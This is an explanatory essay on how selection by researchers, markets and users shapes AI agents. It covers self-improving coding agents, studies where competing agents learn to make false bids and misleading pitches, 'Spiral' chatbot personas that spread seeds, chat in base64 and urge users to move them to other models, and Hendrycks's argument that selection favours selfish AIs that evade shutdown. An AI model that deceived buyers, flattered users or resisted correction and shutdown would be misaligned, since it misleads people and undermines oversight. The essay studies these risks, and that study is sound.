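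After 80 rounds, the share of problems solved had risen from 20 to 50 percent on the SWE-bench benchmark and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on another, Polyglot. The agents had, for example, given themselves a more precise editing tool and learned to try a problem several times and choose the best answer. Eighty offspring is very few by evolutionary standards, since Hintze's population could produce more than 2,000 in one generation. Deliberate changes were far more productive, but also slow and expensive. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

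In one comparison, the original agent wrote all the changes and progress soon slowed, so descendants seem to have become better at improving agents. In another, the software kept only the newest agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. With the archive, agents that scored worse than their parents could still have successful descendants, and the best agent on SWE-bench had two such ancestors. The evolved changes were also useful with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19 percent of the problems and the evolved one 59.5 percent.

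Later systems vary this design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive whole branches of the family tree are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a problem. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also let agents rewrite the procedure that produces changes. The agents' median score at designing reward functions for training robots rose from 0.060 to 0.372, compared with 0.213 when that procedure stayed fixed. Agents that had evolved on some tasks were also better at producing improved agents for a new task, grading mathematics solutions.

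These agents vary and inherit one another's code, but people decide what counts as success. In the original system, Zhang, Hu and colleagues chose the benchmarks and wrote the rule for picking parents, and the agents could change neither. They found no harmful behaviour in the agents, which ran in isolated environments. But they warn that if a benchmark does not measure safety, repeated self-modification could make agents less safe with each generation. The tests and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main *Hyperagents* experiments. The researchers supplied all the computing power and decided how long each run lasted, so an agent could improve its chances of having offspring only by scoring well.

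## What markets and audiences select for in AI agents

Once agents are in ordinary use, customers and platforms do much of the selecting that the researchers' tests did in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Companies run more copies of the agents people pay for, withdraw those that lose money, and can base new agents on successful ones. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) propose studying even the training of AI models on human feedback as cultural selection.

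Choices like these can change a population even if no individual agent changes. Suppose a shop has ten sales agents with cautious instructions and ten with pushy ones, and each month it replaces the two worst sellers with copies of the best. If pushiness sells, nearly all the agents will be pushy within a year, even if none of them can detect that pushiness sells. An agent can also learn by changing its own behaviour after a lost sale. This requires feedback to the agent, whereas selection only requires the shop to keep replacing agents. Either process can fill a market with pushy agents, so only a carefully designed experiment can show which one did.

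### How buyers and platforms choose

Customers abandon AI models quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can switch between companies' models by changing one line of text. Of the versions that were among the most capable at release, the median lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period and kept about 4 percent after a year. Its weights never changed, so it had not become worse. Other companies' newer versions took about four fifths of the lost share. Companies typically stopped offering a version after sixteen months.

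Zhang and colleagues also estimated how these buyers respond to capability and price. A model one standard deviation more capable than an otherwise similar one had about fifteen times its share. Doubling the price was associated with a share about 38 percent lower, though this probably understates the effect of price, because expensive models may have other advantages. The pressure also varied by use. The top versions lost half their share in nine weeks among programmers and in seven months among role-players, but lost none in translation.

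A large enough price difference can still lead many customers to switch models. In mid-2025, closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, handled about 80 percent of the text on OpenRouter. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories handled 23 percent, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). But buyers do not all choose the same model. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) found that people on the same app often use several models.

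Platforms influence which models people see. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site showed some companies' models up to ten times as often as others'. The site also let a few companies test many variants in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

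Picking the highest-scoring of 27 variants partly selects for luck. If all 27 were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top score would be about 20 points above that variant's true level. Successors based on it would not inherit those extra points. Votes can therefore decide which variant a company releases without improving the next generation.

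### Agents that did not know they were competing

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ruled out learning by telling the agents almost nothing. All the agents used the same AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions an agent receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, 20 agents had to do the same calculation, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). They had a tool for submitting answers but none for calculating.

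Each agent started with 1,000 units of play money and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid one unit for every token they wrote. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the software chose one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's instructions "with variation". The rewriting prompt did not mention the payment rules. The researchers did not tell the agents these rules or whether their answers were right, and the agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

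To break even, an agent had to be right 80 percent of the time in the market with fines, and write no more than 100 tokens in the market that charged for text. At the start, the average agent was far from both targets and would have gone bankrupt in about five rounds.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran ten populations in each market and ten more in a neutral condition with no money. In the neutral condition, the software removed two agents at random every round and replaced them with altered copies of randomly chosen agents.

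| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for text | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The instructions had diverged too. Late in the market with fines, they included advice such as "Double-check your calculations". Where text cost money, they included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten populations where text cost money, all the final agents descended from a single founder. This never happened in the neutral condition.

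Accuracy in the neutral populations rose by 29 percentage points with no selection. The rise was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, so it could be chance. It could also have come from biased mutations, if Claude tends to rewrite instructions in ways that make agents work more thoroughly. Such a bias could account for part of the improvement in the market with fines, where accuracy started at the same level as in the neutral populations and ended 27 points higher.

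However, that comparison may understate the effect of selection. The market with fines replaced about 19 agents per run, compared with about 48 in the neutral condition, so biased rewriting had fewer chances to change its agents. The strongest evidence in the experiment that selection changed the agents comes from the market that charged for text, where accuracy ended at 10 percent instead of 67 even though selection had to overcome any bias towards thoroughness. The weakest evidence is the increase in text in the market with fines, because the final length was not significantly greater than in the neutral condition.

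### Traits that nobody priced

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though right answers earned as much as wrong ones. Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, the correlation between accuracy and the amount of text an agent wrote was 0.82. Agents that wrote out their working got more answers right, and instructions that shortened the text also reduced the working.

Biologists call such characteristics correlated traits. Lande and Arnold (1983), in *The Measurement of Selection on Correlated Characters*, set out the standard way to analyse them. The change in a population over one generation is

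Δz = Gβ

Here Δz lists the change in the average of each trait. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how much fitness, relative to the population's average, changes with each trait while the others stay the same. G is a table of heritable variation. It contains the variance of each trait and the covariance of each pair, which measures how far the two vary together. With two traits, the equation becomes

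Δz₁ = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Let trait 1 be the amount an agent writes and trait 2 its accuracy, both measured in standard deviations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a heritable variance of 0.5 and that their covariance is 0.4, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.8. If the market penalises text (β₁ = −0.6) and ignores accuracy (β₂ = 0), then

Δz₁ = 0.5 × (−0.6) = −0.30

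Δz₂ = 0.4 × (−0.6) = −0.24

Accuracy falls almost as fast as the amount of text, even though accuracy has no direct effect on fitness. To hold accuracy steady, the market would have to reward it with β₂ = 0.48. The amount of text would then fall by 0.108 per generation, about a third as fast as before.

Holsinger (2017), in *Selection on multiple characters*, gives a real example from California, a close relative of the snakes that eat poisonous newts. Inland snakes have about 16 more vertebrae in the body and 10 more in the tail than coastal ones. According to the equation, about half of the tail difference was a by-product of selection on the body. That estimate assumes that selection caused the whole difference and that G stayed constant.

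G often changes. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* (Zu, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) tested the equation on lines of *Brassica rapa*, the species that includes the turnip, bred only for height. Most of the plants' scents changed in the predicted direction, but flowers in the short lines became larger when the equation predicted they would become smaller. In the tall lines, most of the heritable variation in height disappeared, so predictions based on the original plants would have become less reliable.

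The correlation between text length and accuracy could change even more abruptly. It exists because a language model without a calculator usually has to write out a long multiplication to get it right. An agent with a calculator could be both brief and accurate, so charging for text would probably do little harm.

Successful individuals can also share traits that selection did not favour. Holsinger describes insects that researchers collected on the shore of Lake Michigan after a storm. The survivors had slightly smaller thoraxes on average than the dead because the storm strongly favoured small wings, which tend to go with small thoraxes. Among insects that were otherwise alike, however, a large thorax improved the odds of survival. Similarly, the best-selling agents may share a habit that customers never wanted.

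### Competition and dishonesty

Dishonesty might become more common as a correlated trait, if persuasive agents tend to exaggerate, or because it could directly help an agent win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people played by another language model chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. A second method also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

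The trained models usually beat their untrained versions, winning up to 57.5 percent of comparisons. Harmful content also increased in nine of ten cases (five kinds of content in each of the two models), despite instructions to stay truthful.

Some of the reported increases are small in absolute terms. False information in Qwen's social media posts rose by 188.6 percent, from 1.66 to 4.79 percent of posts. The share of Llama's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. In Llama's social media posts, false information fell from 7.78 to 5.53 percent, even though the posts became more popular. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric and misleading pitches again increased on average, but false campaign claims did not.

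Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, in 520 of 925 comparisons. But they could not check the product, and a customer who receives the wrong thing may complain or go elsewhere. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training for approval can increase some kinds of dishonesty, but weak evidence of how much would persist in a real market.

In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied agents bidding for contracts. In one of the 50 scenarios, a client wants a website within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so both have a reason to misstate what they can offer. One language model plays the client and chooses a winner from the bids alone, while another compares the bids with the facts.

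After a session of bidding, an agent reviewed what had happened and rewrote its own instructions once. When the original instructions did not mention deception, the six AI models' success rates rose from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent after the rewrite. Most sessions already included at least one false claim before the rewrite, and the share that did rose only from 84–94 percent to 90–98 percent. The increase was clearer in the share of turns containing false claims, which for GPT-5, for example, rose from 64 to 78 percent.

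Agents told to be honest could also win contracts. In a smaller test, Ying and colleagues told agents not to lie because getting caught would ruin their reputation. Gemini won every contract with these instructions, though it still made false claims in roughly 40 percent of its turns. Instructions that encouraged deception worked better in unfamiliar scenarios, where Qwen won every contract with them and 67 percent with the instructions not to lie.

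The paper calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", but the experiment did not test that. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, a rare alternative cannot spread. Testing this would require a population in which successful strategies become more common. In this experiment, each agent revised its own instructions, and no agent was copied. False bids are functional deception, but the agents learned to make them more often without any selection among agents.

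### Cooperation over generations

Competition does not always reward the most selfish agents. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), groups of 12 agents played a game about giving. In each round, one agent in each pair, the donor, could give away part of its resources, and the other received twice that amount. If both have 10 units and the donor gives 5, the donor ends with 5 and the recipient with 20, so the total rises from 20 to 25. Donors could see how generous the recipient had been in its last turn as a donor. No two agents met twice.

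After 12 rounds, the richest half of the agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and wrote their own, and the cycle continued for ten generations. Giving always leaves the donor with less, so generous agents can survive only if others treat them better for it.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, average wealth grew over the generations in three of five runs. First-generation agents gave away at least 50 percent on average in those three runs, and 44 and 47 percent in the other two, so a small difference at the start may have decided the outcome. Cooperation declined with GPT-4o and did not grow reliably with Gemini 1.5 Flash. Letting agents pay to punish others helped the Claude groups but made the Gemini groups much poorer, because they punished too often.

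Selection and learning both operated in this experiment. The software removed the poorer agents, but the new ones knew the rules and could reason about what would work. Vallinder and Hughes noticed that new Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Cooperation might therefore have grown partly through biased mutations, but the experiment had no neutral condition like the one in the arithmetic market, so nobody can say how much. All three AI models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

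A later study, *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), measured what agents with different personas earned against one another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats. It then calculated which personas would spread if above-average earners became more common, though no agents actually reproduced. A persona labelled "dec" (presumably for deceptive) could persist in about a quarter of the cases when agents could not exchange messages, but it disappeared when they could.

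| Study | What changed | Selection among agents or models | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilgrim and colleagues | Mix of instructions in a population | Yes | No |
| Vallinder and Hughes | Mix of strategies in a population | Yes | Yes, from survivors' strategies |
| El and Zou | Weights of a single model | No, only among its texts | Yes |
| Ying and colleagues | An agent's own instructions | No | Yes |

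### How closely toy markets resemble real ones

Most AI services charge by the token, so real customers do have a reason to favor agents with shorter output. But few would keep paying for arithmetic that is wrong nine times in ten. The OpenRouter data suggest that buyers there care a great deal about capability. A market that ignores accuracy is therefore a poor model of programming, where bad code often fails visibly, and a better model of work that nobody checks, such as a summary of a document the customer will never read.

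Variation among real companies' agents also arises differently than in the arithmetic market, where every bankruptcy automatically produced an altered copy of a successful agent. Real companies test deliberate changes and can reject one that sells well but causes harm, so authors disagree about whether selection by customers counts as breeding. Pilgrim and colleagues argue that their rule still broadly describes how companies try out instructions, drop those that fail and copy those that work. That is plausible, but market shares show only which versions people use, not how often a successful agent's instructions become the basis for new agents. Without that number, nobody can estimate how fast real agents evolve this way.

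Most of these experiments leave out reputation. The bidders never had to deliver the website, whereas a real firm that promised 14 days and took 21 might not get another contract. Information about past behaviour seems to matter in the giving game, where cooperation among Claude agents grew less when donors could see only the recipient's last action and not how the recipient's earlier partners had behaved. Platforms can also restrict what companies select for. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

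El and Zou point out that simulated customers may become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping. But their simulated audience never learned from a misleading pitch, and the client in the bidding experiment never became more suspicious, whereas real buyers can learn to spot false claims. Because the audience and client could not change, these experiments can show sellers adapting to an audience, but not an arms race between the two.

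## Chatbot personas that spread through their users

In 2025 some observers began to suspect that users were spreading a kind of chatbot character that no one was marketing. Most later writers start from *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Adele Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. If Lopez is right, these characters are the first AI parasites outside a laboratory, with people as their hosts.

### What Lopez reported

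A persona is the character that a chatbot plays in a conversation. Lopez found many Reddit users who announced that their chatbot had woken up or that an entity had emerged in it. The personas they described were much alike. They claimed to be self-aware, used alchemical symbols, and kept mentioning "the Spiral", which stood for growth and for unity among AIs. Lopez calls them Spiral Personas.

The typical case begins with long conversations between a user and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The user introduces the persona on Reddit, often comes to treat it as a friend or partner, and soon posts mostly text that the chatbot wrote. The user then starts a project with it, such as a website, a discussion group, a manifesto or a campaign for AI rights. Some users publish "seeds", short prompts meant to evoke a similar persona in other people's chatbots. Others make "spores", files that describe a particular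 persona so that a user can restore it in a new chat or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, and they worked about half the time.

Users also carry messages between personas by copying and pasting. In one exchange the chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that software can easily decode but people cannot read unaided. Lopez decoded the messages and found, among other things, commitments to non-violence.

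Lopez calls a persona parasitic only if it both spreads and harms its user. She thinks most qualify, mainly because they reinforce false beliefs. She also thinks that psychosis is the exception and that many cases are benign. One commenter objected that a parasite's host does not volunteer, whereas these users may think they are helping fellow conscious beings. Lopez replied that consent is irrelevant, and compared such users to ants infected with a fungus. She is right about consent, but she has less evidence for harm than for the rest of her account.

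### What the cases can show

Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of accounts by hand. After recording 115 cases on Reddit, she guessed that the total was between 2,000 and the tens of thousands. She later estimated that there were about 10,000 cases at one point in 2025, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?* (2026).

Her collection shows that similar personas turned up in many places, but not how common or uniform such personas are. She searched forums where people discuss AI consciousness, and recognised cases partly by their shared themes. She would probably have missed a persona that spread just as well while talking about investments, or one whose user never posted about it. She also saw few full conversations, so she usually could not tell whether the user or the chatbot had proposed a project, or whether the user had already read someone else's seed.

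*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) later analysed 391,562 messages in the private chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 percent of their messages, and 15.5 percent of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. These logs are much better evidence of harm than public posts. But the researchers chose these people because they reported harm, and many came from a support group, so the percentages don't describe ordinary users. They also don't show whether any persona passed from one user to another.

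Lopez puts ChatGPT's daily users at 190 million, so 10,000 cases would be about one user in 19,000. Cases this rare could easily arise without personas spreading from one user to another.

### The pattern as the parasite

If these personas are parasites, we should be able to use parasitology to predict what they will do next. In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Raymond Douglas worked out some predictions and had three parasitologists read them.

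Douglas argues that the replicator is a pattern of information, not the persona itself. The pattern can exist in both people and AI models and, like a virus, cannot move or act by itself. The persona is a symptom of it. People are hosts because the pattern uses their time and attention, and AI models are hosts because they produce the text.

A persona's manner is therefore a poor guide to the harm it does. A persona might sincerely ask for peace and friendship because patterns that produce such personas get copied more often. A menacing persona may harm nobody. One text in CivAI's *Parasitic AI* describes its speaker as "the echo that learned to lie", but we can infer little from that about what happened to the user who posted it.

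Douglas distinguishes four routes of transmission. He expects them to favour different degrees of harm, depending on how long the pattern needs its user.

| Route | What the pattern needs from the user | Harm Douglas expects |
|---|---|---|
| Long relationship with one user | Weeks or months of conversation | Low |
| Posts that recruit other users | Enough health to post and persuade | Higher |
| Texts that enter the training data of later AI models | One upload | Potentially highest |
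| Messages between AI systems | Nothing, once no person carries them | Unclear, since nothing selects against harm to people |

No pattern can spread best by every route, so Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year. Some would maintain long relationships and others would end quickly. They would also attract different people, as some dropped mysticism for productivity advice, get-rich-quick schemes or reactionary politics. He expected features that help transmission, such as requests for continued existence, to persist, and decorations such as spirals to change. If AI companies suppressed the personas, he expected subtler ones to appear within months. He was less sure about harm, but expected more very mild and very severe cases and fewer in between.

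He also said that finding the personas' style, behaviour and audience unchanged in late 2026 would be evidence against strong selection, and that the comparison with parasites would be less useful if individual personas used several routes at once.

### What had happened by late 2026

The personas became less common. When Lopez checked her original cases again in December 2025, about half were still active. A moderator of a Reddit forum on AI safety, commenting on *Persona Parasitology*, had the impression that such submissions had fallen to between a third and a half of their earlier number. TechRepublic reported that posts dropped sharply after OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026. Newer AI models could still produce similar personas under some conditions.

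Nobody seems to have reported the specialised strains that Douglas predicted. The personas in Lopez's account spread by several routes, since the same user could maintain a relationship, recruit on Reddit and write manifestos for future training data. CivAI, a nonprofit that also tracked personas, found that about 30 percent led to some kind of project. Douglas had said that strains might differentiate slowly if the phenomenon stayed small, because selection would have few generations to work on. But he accepted that parasitology would then help little in predicting what happens.

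People designed the new varieties that appeared. *Spiralware*, by Pollak, surveys commercial chatbots that promise spiritual transformation. One plays the customer's "higher self", another imitates the wellness author Deepak Chopra, and others interpret birth charts. The entrepreneur Robert Edward Grant released a chatbot called The Architect in early 2025 as a free version of ChatGPT trained on his writings. He later moved it to his own platform, and it is now a paid feature of a streaming service. These products aim at different audiences, as Douglas expected of the strains, but their makers chose the audiences and the features. Pollak was struck by how similar the features were, even though the makers probably coordinated very little. Similarity between chatbots is therefore weak evidence that they share an ancestor.

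The prediction about evasion is harder to check. In May 2026, OpenAI gave ChatGPT summaries of earlier safety concerns so it could detect risks that build up gradually. Comparing personas from before and after that change would be a reasonable test, but the result would be hard to interpret because GPT-4o was already gone by then.

### The same AI model and similar conversations

Many critics think the personas are alike because the users were talking to the same AI model about the same subjects. The timing fits this explanation well. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months and a sudden rise at the start of April, just after OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 27 March. An update reaches all users at nearly the same time, whereas an epidemic that started with ten cases and doubled every week would take ten weeks to reach 10,000. Lopez herself considers the update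 the most likely cause.

Tests of AI models also support this explanation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, in which one AI model plays a user and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns, starting from each of 30 prompts. Compared with GPT-4o, GPT-5 flattered the simulated user much less, escalated much less, and disagreed more often. Since the starting prompts were the same, the difference must come largely from the two models.

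An AI model also does not need to have read about the Spiral to behave this way. Lopez induced similar behaviour in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model whose training data ended in August 2024, before the posts of 2025. She was deliberately trying to produce it, so this does not show that Gemma would do it unprompted. Medeiros, a commenter who started several personas from published seeds, concluded that their themes come from the huge human literature on mystery and mysticism. Some users unintentionally gave evidence of independent origins when they complained that other people had stolen insights they had reached with their own chatbots.

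Training chatbots for users' approval can explain why the conversations escalate. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues that chatbots become agreeable because users tend to reward agreement. In its mathematical model, even a user who weighs evidence perfectly can become confident in a false belief. This mechanism works separately in each conversation and doesn't require personas to inherit anything from one another.

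### Whether anything is inherited

One commenter on *Persona Parasitology* argued that the personas do not evolve by natural selection, because training produces an AI model's behaviour and computers copy its weights without errors. That is a good objection to treating GPT-4o as the replicator, but Douglas's replicator is a pattern that can travel as text. Although people can copy a seed exactly, they can also introduce variation by editing it.

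It is less clear whether differences between seeds carry over to the new seeds that their personas write. Suppose one seed emphasises loyalty and another secrecy. If each evokes a persona that writes a new seed with the same emphasis, the difference is heritable. If both just trigger the AI model's usual mystical character, the new seeds will reflect the model more than their parent seeds, and selection will have very little to act on. One user reported that a short string of symbols restored the same persona on AI models from four other companies, although models that reason before answering drifted away from it. That suggests some heredity, but the report comes from one person who was in an altered mental state for much of that time.

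The personas may also reproduce too little for selection to accumulate changes. Suppose that 30 percent of personas lead to a project, as CivAI found, that every project publishes a seed, and that the seed works half the time. If an average of n people try each seed, the number of new personas per persona is

R = 0.3 × n × 0.5 = 0.15n

R would exceed one only if about seven people tried each seed. Brinsa (2026) notes in *A Religion With No Church* that many of the accounts drew little or no engagement. If only one person tried each seed, R would be 0.15. Ten thousand personas that arose independently would then lead to 1,500 in the next generation, 225 in the second and 34 in the third, so about 85 percent of all cases would have no parent. These assumptions are crude, and a few very popular seeds could raise the average a lot, but the example shows how many similar cases can coexist with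 hardly any evolution.

Researchers have also built prompts that spread from one AI application to another by instructing each to repeat them in its output. People designed these prompts to spread, so this ability did not evolve through competition among inherited variants.

### Who benefits

Other critics see the AI companies as the beneficiaries. Users return to a chatbot they feel attached to, so a company that profits from their attention has a reason to maintain that attachment. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, devoted users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days. This can happen with only a company and its customers, without any persona replicating.

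This explanation does not exclude a parasite, since a company and a replicator could both gain from the same user. Users moved their personas from ChatGPT to Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok and Claude, and Lopez reports that the chatbot itself often suggested the move. The explanation does not easily account for that suggestion, because OpenAI gains nothing when its chatbot sends customers to a rival. The suggestion could still be an accidental result of training for approval, if users who fear losing a persona like to hear that it can be saved.

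### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could look for signs of descent that AI models would be unlikely to produce twice by chance. Spirals and flames are useless for this because AI models arrive at them independently. An odd phrase or a spelling mistake would be much better, like the misspelling that marked one mutant's descendants in Hintze's experiments. If personas that shared such a mark also shared habits that other personas lacked, they would probably have inherited those habits.

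Researchers could test heredity directly by starting fresh chats from many different seeds and asking each resulting persona to write a new seed. They would repeat this for several generations on several AI models, with an ordinary request as a control. If families of seeds stayed distinct, the pattern would have heredity. If they instead converged on one style for each model, the similarity would come from the models. The experiment would not require deceiving users or putting them at risk.

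To also show selection, someone would have to track public seeds and find that inherited differences affected how many successors they left. A record of whether each user had read a seed before the persona appeared would help most, because it would separate new infections from independent cases. If companies profit from the personas but nothing is inherited, cases should rise and fall with changes to the chatbots, however many seeds remain online. The drop after GPT-4o's retirement fits that explanation, since the old seeds remained. But it would also fit a parasite adapted to GPT-4o that had lost its main host.

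## Whether AI evolution is breeding or natural selection

OpenAI retired GPT-4o although many users wanted to keep it. People still make nearly all the decisions about which AI systems to copy and which to drop, much as dog breeders decide which dogs to breed. Since 2023, philosophers, biologists and AI researchers have debated whether such decisions let people control what AI systems become.

### Hendrycks's argument

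The debate began when Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that evolution will probably make the most influential AI systems selfish. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit.

Hendrycks starts from Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. AI systems vary because companies and users adapt them for different purposes. New systems resemble older ones because developers copy or imitate the older ones, or reuse their designs and training data. Some systems also spread more than others. In his account, systems don't have to copy themselves, because a system also passes on its traits when a rival company imitates it.

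He then argues that competition will weaken people's control over which systems spread, because companies and countries that refuse to delegate decisions to AI will fall behind. Checking every decision an AI makes is slow and expensive, so a company whose AI has produced good advertisements for a year may let it plan the next campaign alone, and later give it a bank account and the power to hire people. Hendrycks sees a long trend toward weaker control. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect, while large language models have abilities that surprised even their developers.

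With less human control, selection should favour selfish systems. An AI instructed "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, and a system that is hard to switch off will usually last longer. Animals sometimes help one another, mostly relatives or partners that can return the favour, but Hendrycks doubts that kinship or reciprocity would lead AI systems to treat people well once they were more capable than people at everything.

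He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads a system's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends it. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, and so, often, is an AI that takes over somebody's job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AIs that help people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. A cash machine that replaced a bank clerk would meet this definition. Evidence that AI systems are becoming selfish in this broad sense would therefore not show that they will resist being switched off, which is the more frightening part of the prediction.

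### Cowen's objection and a formal model

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had only a verbal argument, although biology and economics have many formal models of selection. Cowen pointed out that few of us try to hire ruthless assistants. He wanted a model to reflect that people copy and recommend the AIs that please them, so AIs should evolve to please us, at least for a while. He also wanted it to reflect that people can reward AIs for doing what they want and stop investing in those that don't.

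Six months later, in Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he wrote that "we finally have a model of some of these claims". The model's conclusion was worse than he might have hoped. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model an economy of machines that make both consumer goods and new machines. A number in each machine's software, h, sets how much of its output goes into new machines before it makes anything for people. Each new machine runs a copy of its maker's software, with occasional small errors.

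Suppose a machine wears out after producing 3 units. If h is 1, it replaces itself and leaves 2 units for people. A mutant with an h of 1.1 leaves 1.9 units but has 10 percent more successors.

If buyers can read the software exactly, the price of such mutants falls, firms run them less, and they eventually die out. But if buyers can judge a machine only from imprecise signs of its performance, small mutations spread. Although a mutant that differs only slightly from a normal machine gains little, buyers are also much less likely to notice it. Ely and Szentes prove that as mutations get smaller, the effect of prices shrinks faster than the mutant's advantage.

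A simplified version shows why this matters. Let ε be the mutant's advantage, as a fraction, and suppose that the market reduces its reproduction by kε², where k is larger when inspection is better. The mutant spreads if

ε > kε², or ε < 1/k

When k is 50, the market eliminates any mutant with an advantage above 2 percent. A mutant with a 1 percent advantage loses half of that advantage to the market but still grows by 0.5 percent per generation. Raising k to 500 lowers the limit to 0.2 percent, but no finite k lowers it to zero. In the full model, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and people consume nothing.

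Cowen suggested changing several of the model's assumptions. Rising costs might stop the machines from multiplying indefinitely, people could have better options than destroying the mutants they detect, and the mutants might displace other machines instead of people. Firms in the model also cannot change the software that machines pass on, whereas a real company could erase a faulty version and reinstall an older one. It would have plenty of time to do so, because a mutant with an advantage of 0.5 percent needs about 920 generations to go from 1 percent of the population to half. The model is therefore good evidence that competition alone may not remove slightly selfish machines, but it does little to show that people would let the problem grow until they had nothing left.

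### What breeding changes

Boudry and Friederich (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025) accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They argue that Hendrycks uses a minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts its results from what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed.

An equation that Hendrycks himself cites supports them. The Price equation, named after the American population geneticist George Price, describes how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. If the population stays the same size, it is

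Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an individual's value for the trait, w is its number of successors, and Δz̄ is the change in the average. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if individuals with more of the trait have more successors. The last term is the average difference in the trait between individuals and their successors, weighted by number of successors.

Let z be 1 for an AI system that obeys its users and 0 for one that doesn't, and suppose half the systems obey. If obedient systems have 1.2 successors on average and disobedient ones 0.8, the covariance between z and the number of successors is 0.1, and the obedient share rises from 50 to 60 percent. If the averages are swapped, it falls to 40 percent. The calculation is the same whether satisfied customers or a struggle over computer chips caused the difference. Lewontin's conditions therefore imply that some trait will spread,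 but they don't determine whether that trait will be obedience.

The last term matters too, because developers can change a system's successors. Suppose competition favours disobedience, so that the covariance is −0.1, but developers retrain a quarter of the disobedient systems' successors to obey. The retraining adds 0.15, so obedience still rises to 55 percent. Deliberate changes can outweigh selection if developers can tell which systems need them.

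Boudry and Friederich describe such differences using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of Darwinian spaces. Godfrey-Smith places populations along several dimensions, with some being clear examples of natural selection and others marginal ones. The table applies the dimensions that Boudry and Friederich discuss most.

| Dimension | Clear example of natural selection | AI development today |
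|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and mixing of parents' genes | Mostly engineers' decisions |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Sometimes a whole new design |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many systems, including competitors' |
| Who selects | Nobody | Developers, customers and regulators |

Boudry and Friederich consider the last row the most important. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or preventing them from breeding. The dogs competed to reproduce, but aggression was a disadvantage. An animal is usually considered domesticated if people control its reproduction. House cats only partly meet this standard, since most choose their own mates.

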